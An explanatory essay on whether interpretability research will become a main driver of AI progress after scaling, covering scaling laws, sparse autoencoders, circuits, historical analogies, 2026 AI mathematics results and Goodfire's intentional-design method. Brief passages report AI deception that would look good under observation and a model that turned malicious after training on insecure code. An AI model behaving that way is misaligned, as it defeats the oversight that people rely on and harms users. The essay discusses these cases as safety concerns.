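# Will interpretability research become a main driver of AI progress after scaling?

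## What the forecast claims and what its terms mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn from examples to produce text by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. For most of the past decade, developers improved them mainly by scaling, which means increasing computing power, model size and training data. Some researchers forecast that the next large gains will come from interpretability, the study of how a trained model produces its outputs, using its internal numbers as well as its behavior. Developers now train a model and then find out what it can do, and these researchers argue that developers could design a better one if they understood what goes on inside it.

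The forecast responds to the way neural networks acquire their abilities. Programmers write ordinary software instruction by instruction, but a neural network learns through training. It makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, this produces a working model whose internal organization nobody chose. Developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made the same point by comparing them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

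### Compute, data and algorithms

Accounts of AI progress usually attribute it to three inputs. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, including network design and training procedure, and a better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, training datasets about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency between twofold and sixfold. Gains from interpretability would mostly count as algorithmic.

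Scaling appeals to developers partly because its returns are predictable. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 established what *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls the classical scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and compute to its loss. Loss measures prediction error: it falls as the model gives higher probability to the word that actually comes next. In its simplest form a scaling law reads

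L(C) = L₀ + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.1. Ten times the compute then shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about a fifth, and halving that part takes about a thousand times the compute. Progress of this kind is steady and expensive.

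A new method can improve on this curve by lowering A, which saves the same proportion of compute in every training run, or by raising α, which saves a larger proportion in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the post-2017 transformer refinements they tested saved a small, roughly constant proportion of compute. Their experiments used networks of at most 29 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. But if they are roughly right, nobody can cleanly separate progress due to algorithms from progress due to compute, because the best algorithms produced such large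 savings only for developers who also kept adding compute.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a developer who can predict it may still not know which abilities the model will have. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing data on how performance on specific tasks changes with loss. A simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also treats predicting task performance as an unsolved problem.

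Under controlled conditions, task accuracy often follows a simple curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even when their designs differ, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. So a developer who keeps that mix fixed can learn a good deal from small runs. But these curves don't show what the model learned from a given example or how it uses what it learned. Supporters of the forecast think this missing knowledge could improve performance a great deal.

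The phrase "after scaling" also needs some care, because developers have already found one successor to ever larger initial training runs, and it also uses compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of the gains since January 2025 to post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model after it has learned to predict text) and to letting models compute for longer before they answer.

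### What researchers look for inside a model

When asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a good model answers "Austin". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses this example in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and it is simple enough to introduce all the basic terms.

A neuron is a small unit that takes in numbers from the previous layer of the network, combines them according to its weights and passes on a result, called its activation. Researchers also use the word for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces. The Dallas question produces a long list of activations at every layer.

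Early work on image models found some neurons that each detected a recognizable concept, including a car detector that drew on wheel detectors. In language models, though, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, and a neuron that is active for Texas might be just as active for cooking instructions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations, usually spread over many neurons, that represent a recognizable concept. Barez and colleagues add a causal requirement. If a pattern is the model's Texas feature, strengthening or weakening it should change what the model does with Texas.

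Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share neurons. This is possible because a space with a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, and concepts stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only a little. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can also come to respond to several concepts in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

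A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo the packing. It rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training penalizes both rebuilding errors and nonzero entries, so the network learns to describe each input with a few entries. Each entry is a candidate feature, which people or other AI models label by looking at the texts that activate it most. On the Dallas question, the active entries would ideally include "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital". Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, and he suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

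To build a probe, a researcher starts with a concept, such as Texas, collects the model's activations on texts that involve it and texts that don't, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about Texas, but the model may not use it.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out part of a model's computation. In Amodei's account of the example, the "Dallas" feature triggers the "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Researchers can test this causal claim by suppressing the "Texas" feature. If "Austin" remains just as likely, the account is wrong or at least incomplete. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a single model to contain millions.

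### The narrow and the broad sense of interpretability

The work just described is usually called mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, coined the term, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its later use. The first explicit definition, from 2021, compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break this reverse engineering into three steps: dividing the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Barez and colleagues require the work to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervention. These definitions all fall under the narrow sense of interpretability. Usage has since become looser. Saphra and Wiegreffe found people applying "mechanistic" to any inspection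 of a model's internals, to anything a particular research community produces, and even to interpretability research as a whole.

The broad sense covers any careful study of networks' internal behavior, whether or not it identifies parts and algorithms. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, defends it in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). One of his examples is how transformers track word order. Researchers studied the limits of the early scheme, partly by examining what trained models had learned, and then devised schemes that helped models handle very long texts. Potts counts this work as interpretability even though nobody reverse-engineered a network in the narrow sense. He also argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave.

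If that is the standard, the forecast is close to true by definition, and it predicts no change because it was equally true throughout the years of scaling. In the narrow sense, the forecast is a bold claim about new techniques, and much of the evidence supporters cite from the history of network design does not clearly apply.

The two senses are easy to mix up. In answering the complaint that interpretability has not improved models, Potts credits it with improvements that came from informal, ad hoc analysis. A few paragraphs later, Potts discusses an episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o model began to flatter its users excessively. Informal analysis found the cause there too, but Potts treats interpretability as having played no meaningful part, because no circuit or mechanistic analysis was involved. Each judgment is reasonable on its own, but together they show how the same sort of work can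 count as a success for the field or as evidence that the field played no part.

A workable test for the broad sense is to credit interpretability with a change to a model when findings from examining the model's activations or weights helped shape that change. This excludes training two versions of a model and keeping the one with the higher score, even though the team learns something useful from the comparison.

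### Four versions of the claim

People who say that interpretability will drive AI progress may have quite different claims in mind. In order of increasing strength:

1. Interpretability helps at the margin. It sometimes finds a fault or suggests an adjustment that makes a model somewhat better.
2. Interpretability is one important source of gains, comparable with other productive lines of research on algorithms or data.
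3. Interpretability is the main driver, meaning the source of the largest share of capability gains over a stated period.
4. No further breakthrough is possible without it.

A few good examples would be enough to show that interpretability helps at the margin. To show that it is an important source of progress, researchers would need a pattern of gains that persist in the largest models, where developers have many other ways to improve performance. Sharkey and colleagues list better training and better network design among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, which fits either claim. They also state that a model's capabilities don't depend on humans understanding its mechanisms, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability is necessary.

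William Benzon makes the strongest claim in *The next major AI breakthrough, Part 1* (2025), on the blog New Savanna. He is unsure when understanding will arrive but sure that the next breakthrough requires it. He and his critics may not agree on what counts as a breakthrough, however, because he treats everything from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to the reasoning models of late 2024 as a single one. A critic could therefore point to several years of rapid progress without refuting his claim.

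Interpretability could be necessary for progress without being its main driver. A new design might require some insight into a model's internals, while most of the resulting gain comes from the compute that developers then use on it. Interpretability might also supply the largest share of progress over five years even if developers could have made the same gains another way.

Comparing shares requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) uses the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a new method. If training compute continues to grow fivefold a year, the main-driver claim requires interpretability to deliver a gain of more than fivefold every year, and a larger gain than every other line of research.

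For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while compute grew by roughly seven orders of magnitude. Because these gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where compute supplied about three fifths of the total. Other researchers think the figure for algorithms may be ten times too high, which would raise compute's share. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the move to the transformer accounted for a factor of about 350. Interpretability would therefore have to contribute considerably more than the transformer did to become the main driver in a comparable period, unless the growth of compute slows sharply.

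Large gains on single tests would not be enough to show that interpretability research had become a main driver of AI progress. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine improved its results on some benchmarks by more than a twentyfold increase in training compute would, and cost about 0.1% as much as the original training. They warn that such gains are often specific to one domain, whereas extra training compute tends to improve performance generally.

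### A field built for safety

Most people who argue for interpretability want it for safety and are not making a forecast about capability. Amodei makes the best-known case in an essay, where he argues that developers cannot rule out dangerous tendencies, such as deception, just by watching a model's behavior, since a deceptive model would behave well under observation. He says they need something like an MRI scan that shows what is going on inside the model. He bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and set a goal for Anthropic of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

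Saphra and Wiegreffe describe an interpretability community that many researchers joined out of concern that AI might threaten human existence, and that received millions of dollars in grants from charities with the same concern. Some members argued against publishing results at all for fear of advancing dangerous capabilities, so they evidently took seriously the idea that interpretability could make models more powerful. Potts now advises the field to diversify away from safety and to collect more concrete successes in improving models. The company Goodfire already treats safety and model improvement as one program, in which interpretability lets developers design models intentionally.

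Interpretability has never had many researchers, and those who set out to detect deception had little reason to try to raise benchmark scores. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* guesses that there are fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* guesses that in early 2025 the field had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. A short list of improvements from so small an effort is weak evidence that interpretability cannot improve models, though it also gives no reason to think that ten times the effort would produce ten times the improvements.

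The safety case is also hard to reconcile with the claim that further breakthroughs require understanding, because it assumes that models can keep improving while their builders do not understand them. Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and worried that interpretability would lose. He wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before he expected to have a reliable way to see inside them.

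## The view that the next breakthrough requires understanding

Amodei expected very capable AI to arrive before anyone could reliably understand its inner workings, but Benzon argues in *The next major AI breakthrough, Part 1* that developers will make no further major breakthrough until they know how language models work inside. Their understanding needn't be complete, but it has to be good enough to deliberately engineer a model for a specific kind of performance. Benzon regards today's techniques, including prompt engineering (carefully wording instructions to a model) and longer computation before an answer, as workarounds. He finds some of them inspired, but expects most to fall out of use once researchers understand the models.

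Benzon dates the forecast only loosely. In February 2025 he vaguely remembered writing that understanding would take 5 to 10 years, couldn't find the passage, and saw no reason to change the figure. That would mean roughly 2030 to 2035.

In December 2023 Benzon made an earlier prediction that by the end of 2024 researchers would understand the insides of language models well enough for worries about their unintelligibility to be fading. Researchers would instead be working out how to index a model's contents and use the index to control it. Benzon later quoted this passage and judged the prediction wrong, but still thought it had picked the right technical problem. This failure is a reason to give little weight to the estimate of 5 to 10 years. It is little evidence about whether a breakthrough requires understanding, because that is a separate question from how soon understanding will come.

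By early 2026 Benzon had also lost interest in mechanistic interpretability because, he writes in *Why Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Phenomenology* (2026), it seemed to pile up detail that didn't amount to much. Claude wrote the rest of that post, including an estimate that the work will take a generation. Benzon (2026) compares the field to someone who studies the stonework of medieval cathedrals to learn their design principles. Studying the stones alone will never explain the flying buttresses, which are there because a high vault pushes the walls apart. In *Séb Krier needs to rethink* (2026), Benzon puts next-word prediction at the level of the stones and a model's apparent beliefs and wants at the level of the overall design. He argues that nobody knows what lies in between.

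Benzon's evidence for this middle level comes from a simple experiment. He gave Claude 4.5 a fairy tale about Princess Aurora, who calms a dragon by singing, and asked for the same story with a different hero. When the hero was Prince Alfred, the model changed little besides the name and the hair. When the hero was named XP-708-DQ, it turned the whole tale into science fiction, in which a maintenance android calms a rogue warship by transmitting a signal. The new version still had five paragraphs, and the events in each played the same role as in the original. Benzon says it is as though the model had a grammar of stories, but adds that he doesn't quite believe this either.

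The experiment also provides some evidence against Benzon's forecast. In 2023 ChatGPT 3.5 refused to tell the story with "a colorless green idea" as the hero, because the phrase is a famous example of grammatical nonsense. In 2026 Claude 4.5 wrote a coherent version. This is not a breakthrough, but developers improved the ability that Benzon finds mysterious while, by his own account, nobody could map the structure behind it.

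### Steam engines, breeding and the case for theory

Benzon's view draws obvious support from the history of technology. Engineers built steam engines long before physicists worked out thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, and farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Amodei has called developers' lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". But Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, sees a precedent in the steam engine and thinks mechanistic interpretability may be a counterpart to thermodynamics.

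Ball does not claim that progress has to wait for this theory. The comparison also appears in Benzon's February 2025 post, but there it comes from Claude 3.5, in a conversation that Benzon reproduces, and the point is only that theory made later development more efficient. To support the claim that a breakthrough requires understanding, the argument would have to run something like this:

1. Trial and error can produce a working technology, but its returns eventually run out.
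2. The next large improvement then comes only after someone explains why the technology works.
3. Developers have built language models by trial and error, and the returns are running out.
4. So the next large improvement in language models will come only after someone explains why they work.

The steam engine gives the second premise only limited support. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, cut fuel use by more than half. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, but few engineers read it, and thermodynamics took its modern form only around 1850. Meanwhile, engines kept improving. According to the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari, mine engineers in Cornwall published monthly performance figures from 1811 and copied whatever worked. Over about three decades, the water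 an average engine could raise per ton of coal roughly tripled.

Theory did matter later. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's work to design a far more efficient engine, although he had to abandon his original plan before he got one running. So theory can lead engineers to designs they might not have reached by tinkering, but this is a weaker claim than the second premise.

Watt's condenser is perhaps the better comparison for interpretability. While working on a model of Newcomen's engine, Watt measured its steam use and found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which the engine cooled on every stroke. He solved the problem by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. He needed careful measurements of what was happening inside the machine, but not a general theory of heat engines. Interpretability in the broad sense can work the same way when researchers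 find out why one component performs badly and replace it.

Breeding has a similar history. In the eighteenth century Robert Bakewell transformed English sheep by choosing which animals to mate, without knowing about genes. Genetics later made new methods possible. To produce hybrid maize, breeders first create inbred lines that grow worse than ordinary plants, then cross them. Someone guided only by each season's harvest would have had little reason to try this. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) also notes that people studied heredity before they discovered the role of DNA. He concludes that a theory of large-scale behavior doesn't require a theory of the small parts, but that a theory of the small parts can show when to trust the large-scale theory and where it will fail.

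History also offers no way to tell when trial and error is about to stop producing improvements. Someone who claimed in 1780 that engines couldn't get much better without a theory of heat would have been wrong for at least two generations. A correct theory can also take a long time to produce better results. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's sun-centered model was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's older Earth-centered one. Interpretability could likewise be the right approach and still do worse than ordinary methods on every benchmark, but then a forecast that it will soon drive progress would be wrong.

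### Potts and Olah on what theory could add

Potts makes a more general case for theory, arguing that deep causal theories always lead to transformative techniques and products. He is answering people who regard AI as an engineering discipline and think that, at this stage, gathering evidence messily is more efficient than stopping to look for explanations. He compares them to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics and structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind shear.

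The engineering example helps to show that builders need theory most when they go beyond what they have tried before and can't risk learning from failure. Bridge builders got by on experience and fairly simple calculations until they began to build much longer and lighter decks, and in 1940 the wind tore apart the new Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. AI developers also go beyond what they have tried before with every larger model, but they can usually recover from failures of capability. A disappointing training run costs money, and small trial runs catch many mistakes in advance. Potts wants someone to be working on theory, but he accepts that caution about over-investing in it may be reasonable and gives no date, so it would be a mistake to read his argument as a forecast.

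Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, based on long exchanges with Olah, describes how Olah thought understanding models might change the way developers build them. In this account, machine learning researchers mostly try many techniques on standard benchmarks and keep whatever scores best. Olah hoped the field would move to "deliberate design", in which researchers use interpretability tools to find out why a model behaves as it does and improve it accordingly. He also hoped much of the field would stop building new models and catalog the circuits in existing ones. Goodfire has since built its business around a related idea.

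Olah thought the main question was whether principled design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which software generates and tests many network designs. In a comment on Hubinger's post, he called architecture search and ordinary machine learning formidable competitors, and thought principled design would need a great deal of progress to catch up. This partly reassured him, because it meant interpretability could bring significant benefits before it sped up capabilities progress.

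Theory can also work together with trial and error. A theory that explains why one family of designs fails lets experimenters drop that family and use their compute on others. They would end up with a better model, thanks partly to theory and largely to trial and error, but still wouldn't fully understand it. This seems the most realistic way for understanding to speed up progress, and it doesn't require anyone to understand language models first.

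### A theory that might explain scaling

The quanta hypothesis is the kind of theory that Benzon's forecast calls for. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed it in 2023, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, to explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. They suppose that a model learns separate pieces, called quanta, each a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks. Some quanta help with a large share of text, others almost never matter, and models learn the most useful ones first.

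Suppose that the k-th most useful piece matters for a share of predictions

p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

and that learning a piece lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it matters. A model that has learned the first n pieces then still pays for all the ones it lacks. Adding up their shares gives

L(n) − L₀ ∝ Σ_{k>n} k^(−(α+1)) ≈ n^(−α) / α

where L₀ is again the floor. If a larger model has room for proportionally more pieces, its loss follows a power law in model size, as in the scaling laws that researchers have measured. Each piece arrives in a jump, but there are so many of them that the average looks smooth.

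Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data that combined many small, separate tasks, where the main assumption holds by construction. They also looked for quanta in small language models by grouping predictions with similar gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. Some groups looked like distinct skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that everything a large model knows divides up this way.

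Olah has similarly speculated that larger models may acquire more circuits, each of which reduces the loss, and that complex circuits may need simpler ones to form first. If researchers could map these dependencies and measure how much capacity each circuit uses and how much it reduces the loss, they might explain both the course of training and the scaling laws. His best example so far is induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text and can cause a visible bump in the loss curve.

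A theory like this could show developers which rare but valuable skills a model lacks, so they could add examples that teach those skills. It could also explain why no shortcut exists. If knowledge consists of a vast number of unrelated pieces, each needing its own examples and its own capacity in the network, then acquiring it may require large models and large datasets. Carnot's theory did something similar in part, by setting a limit on efficiency that no engine could exceed. Researchers could therefore explain scaling and find that the best policy is to continue it.

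### The mathematical results of 2026

Events since February 2025 directly test Benzon's claim, and those in mathematics are the hardest to reconcile with it. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes how leading models went from struggling with arithmetic in 2023 to nearly matching the world's best high-school competitors in 2025. But according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, no single new result was a world-beating breakthrough as of April 2026.

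That judgment was soon out of date. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in discrete geometry. In September OpenAI settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 autonomous AI agents. A month later OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

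The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a particular function equals zero. If true, it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out. On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had improved a longstanding bound on a related problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and specialists confirmed it the next day.

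Few people expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Alpöge chose the direction of the work, but he says in a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

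Benzon's view is hard to reconcile with how recent progress happened. In under four years, developers went from models that struggled with arithmetic to one that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, without first working out how such models think. As late as February 2026, Benzon wrote that no one could map the structure inside them. Accounts of the proof describe how Alpöge used Claude, not how Anthropic trained it, so interpretability may have contributed to the training. But there is no sign that Anthropic understood models in the way Benzon has in mind, well enough to specify this ability in advance and build a model to match.

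### Why the claim needs a definition of "breakthrough"

Benzon could reply that these are breakthroughs in mathematics, not in AI. As far as outsiders can tell, the models are still language models trained to predict text, then trained further and given a great deal of computing time. Setting 10,000 agents to work on one problem looks like an extension of existing methods. Since Benzon counts reasoning models as part of the current breakthrough, he could consistently count their successors as part of it too.

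This reply doesn't depend on whether the proofs contain new mathematical ideas, because a familiar kind of AI system could produce proofs with or without them. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had already toyed with. Maynard told Scientific American that Claude's August result, by contrast, seemed to provide the new idea that the problem had needed.

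But the reply commits Benzon to defining a breakthrough by its method, and by that definition the transformer is a counterexample. It was a new method in 2017, and its inventors came up with it without the kind of understanding he says is necessary. He avoids this problem by treating the whole period as one long breakthrough, but that leaves him with a single case, and that breakthrough also happened without understanding.

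He could also define a breakthrough as the ability to engineer models with capabilities chosen in advance, and some of his wording comes close to this. The claim would then be true only because the definition already includes understanding.

Critics who define breakthroughs by results also face a problem, because milestones often look less important once reached. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Math Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and Patel now says in *Grant Sanderson* that he was right. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also turn out to be one more benchmark. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding.

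Still, if supporters of the claim can decide after each success that it wasn't a breakthrough, no event can count against them. They need to say beforehand how large an improvement would count, over what range of tasks, and how different the method would have to be from those in use at the time of the forecast. Benzon specified none of this. If "breakthrough" has its ordinary meaning, his claim is false, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by these means is a major breakthrough in what AI can do.

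This view would be easier to defend if it were limited to tasks with no definite test of success, such as judging a long-term plan. Many valuable tasks are of this kind, and developers might gain much more on them from knowing what a model has learned. Mathematics, by contrast, suits trial and error unusually well because a proof checker can verify each attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test.

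## The view that interpretability will turn training into design

Benzon thinks developers must understand their models before the next breakthrough, but he doesn't describe how they would use that understanding to build a better model. The AI company Goodfire has the most developed proposal. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, calls the approach intentional design and describes it in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). Developers would use interpretability during training to see what the model is about to learn from each example, then choose which of those lessons it learns.

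McGrath compares this to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering. Breeders choose among finished animals, and AI developers similarly train a model, test it, adjust the data or settings and train again. McGrath would like training to work more like a thermostat, which continuously measures and corrects the temperature. Ordinary training already does this for one quantity, the error. McGrath said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that controlling a process requires a way to observe it as well as a way to act on it, and that interpretability could let developers observe everything the model is learning, not just its error.

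### Why ordinary training wastes information

If a model works through a math problem in ten steps and makes a mistake in the seventh, a common form of reinforcement learning gives it a single reward based on the final answer, which is wrong. That reward carries at most one bit of information, and training on it makes all ten steps less likely, including the nine good ones. The good steps also appear in successful solutions, so the model eventually learns to keep them, but this takes many attempts. A teacher's comment, such as "you dropped a minus sign in step seven", provides more than three bits just by identifying one step in ten, and it also describes the mistake. McGrath quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calls learning from such limited rewards "sucking supervision through a straw".

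This is a fair criticism of rewards and preference labels, but it doesn't show that developers need interpretability. They can already ask a model to revise its answer in response to a comment and train it on the revised version. McGrath needs the narrower claim that a model learns more from a comment when developers use the comment to change the relevant parts of the network directly. His essay gives reasons to expect this but no measurements.

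McGrath also argues that every training example teaches a model things nobody intended. For example, a model trained on many texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate gets better at arithmetic, but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. When he analyzed one such text, he found that it also encouraged cheerful language and sentences that begin with "So".

Some unintended lessons are more serious. Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and had a small part in that work, says the altered models also became generally less capable, so developers would probably not have released them. Ordinary preference training can have side effects too. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit institute that releases its models and training data, describes how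 Goodfire used those data to trace unwanted behavior. It warns that training may weaken a safeguard in some contexts even when it improves the model overall.

Developers now deal with this mainly by collecting large and varied datasets, hoping that accidental patterns cancel out. That is harder in reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own examples during training, so nobody can read them in advance.

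### What intentional design promises

McGrath expects that if developers could choose among the lessons in each example, models would learn from far fewer examples and people could correct them in ordinary language. He doesn't want anyone to write a network by hand. He says Goodfire believes in scaling, and he expects added compute to improve models much more than it does now. That is also his answer to the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument for general methods that use more computation. In the scaling law, he is predicting a smaller A or a larger α. Nobody has yet measured either effect for intentional design.

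The saving in examples matters because the method itself uses compute. In March, McGrath said that some versions use little extra compute and others a substantial amount. He hopes that if one example could replace a hundred, developers could use a hundred times as much compute on it. That figure is hypothetical, but suppose each example did replace a hundred and took ten times as much compute to process. Post-training would then use a tenth as much compute. If it had made up 30% of all training compute, the total would fall by 27%. This would be useful, but far below the more than fivefold yearly gain that the main-driver claim requires. The benefit could be larger where good examples are scarce, or if developers used the savings to teach the model much more.

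McGrath expects nearly all of the early benefit to come in post-training, because by then the model has formed most of the concepts that interpretability tools label. Earlier in training the concepts are still forming, and he considers working with them a second extremely hard problem.

Goodfire's own view of post-training suggests a limit to intentional design. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (August 2026) that most of what a model knows comes from its initial training, and that post-training mostly makes unlikely behavior more likely. If he is right, intentional design would at first bring out abilities a model already has and create few new ones. That could still be valuable, since post-training has supplied a growing part of recent gains. But the method would depend on someone else having first trained a strong model,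 probably with a great deal of compute.

### How the method reads a gradient

The essay's demonstration relies on a sparse autoencoder. Each of its features has a direction, which is the pattern it adds to the layer, and an activation, which measures how strongly it is present at a given word. The gradient at that layer says how the error would change if each number in the layer rose slightly. Training tries to move the numbers the opposite way, so that the error falls. The procedure runs as follows:

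1. Run a text through the model and calculate the gradient at each word.
2. For each feature, take the inner product of its direction with the gradient. This means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.
3. Multiply by the feature's activation at that word, and average over all the words in the text.
4. Look up the feature's label, which another AI model has written.
5. Select which of these changes the model should learn.

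For a text of T words, the score of feature k is

s_k = (1/T) · Σ_t a_{k,t} · (d_k · g_t)

where d_k is the feature's direction, a_{k,t} is its activation at word t, and g_t is the gradient there. A negative score means that a stronger feature would reduce the error, so training tends to strengthen it.

McGrath would have a language model make the selection for each example. It could follow a user's comment, such as "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", or a written constitution that describes how the finished model should behave. It might also reverse a lesson, so that pirate texts teach the model not to talk like a pirate.

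A feature with zero activation throughout the text scores zero however strongly the gradient points along it, so the method can miss a concept that training is about to introduce. The scores also describe how the gradient pushes on activations, but training changes weights, which affect how the model handles every other text too. McGrath calls this way of reading gradients somewhat hacky and says the field needs much better ones.

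An invented example, with a layer of only two numbers and a text of one word, shows how the calculation works. The arithmetic feature has direction (1, 0) and activation 2. The pirate-speech feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 1. The gradient is (−0.5, −1.0). The scores are

arithmetic: 2 × (1 × −0.5 + 0 × −1.0) = −1.0

pirate speech: 1 × (0.6 × −0.5 + 0.8 × −1.0) = −1.1

Both are negative, so training strengthens both features. Now suppose the developer wants the arithmetic without the pirate. The obvious solution is to remove the part of the gradient that lies along the pirate direction, which researchers call projecting it out:

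(−0.5, −1.0) + 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

The pirate score is now zero, as intended, but the arithmetic score has become 2 × 0.16 = +0.32. A positive score means that training will weaken the feature, so the developer's attempt to stop the model from talking like a pirate will make it worse at arithmetic.

This happens because the two directions overlap, so any push along the pirate direction is also partly a push along the arithmetic direction. In this example, the overlap accounted for more than the whole arithmetic score. The example exaggerates the problem, since two random directions in a layer of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by only about 0.016, compared with 0.6 here. But directions for related concepts overlap more than random ones, and the damage can add up when a developer removes many features at once.

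The developer could avoid the damage by changing the gradient to (−0.5, 0.375), which makes the pirate score zero and keeps the arithmetic score at −1.0. A real model may have many more features than dimensions, so generally no edit can protect all of them exactly, though a developer could protect the most important ones.

### Why Goodfire tries not to fight gradient descent

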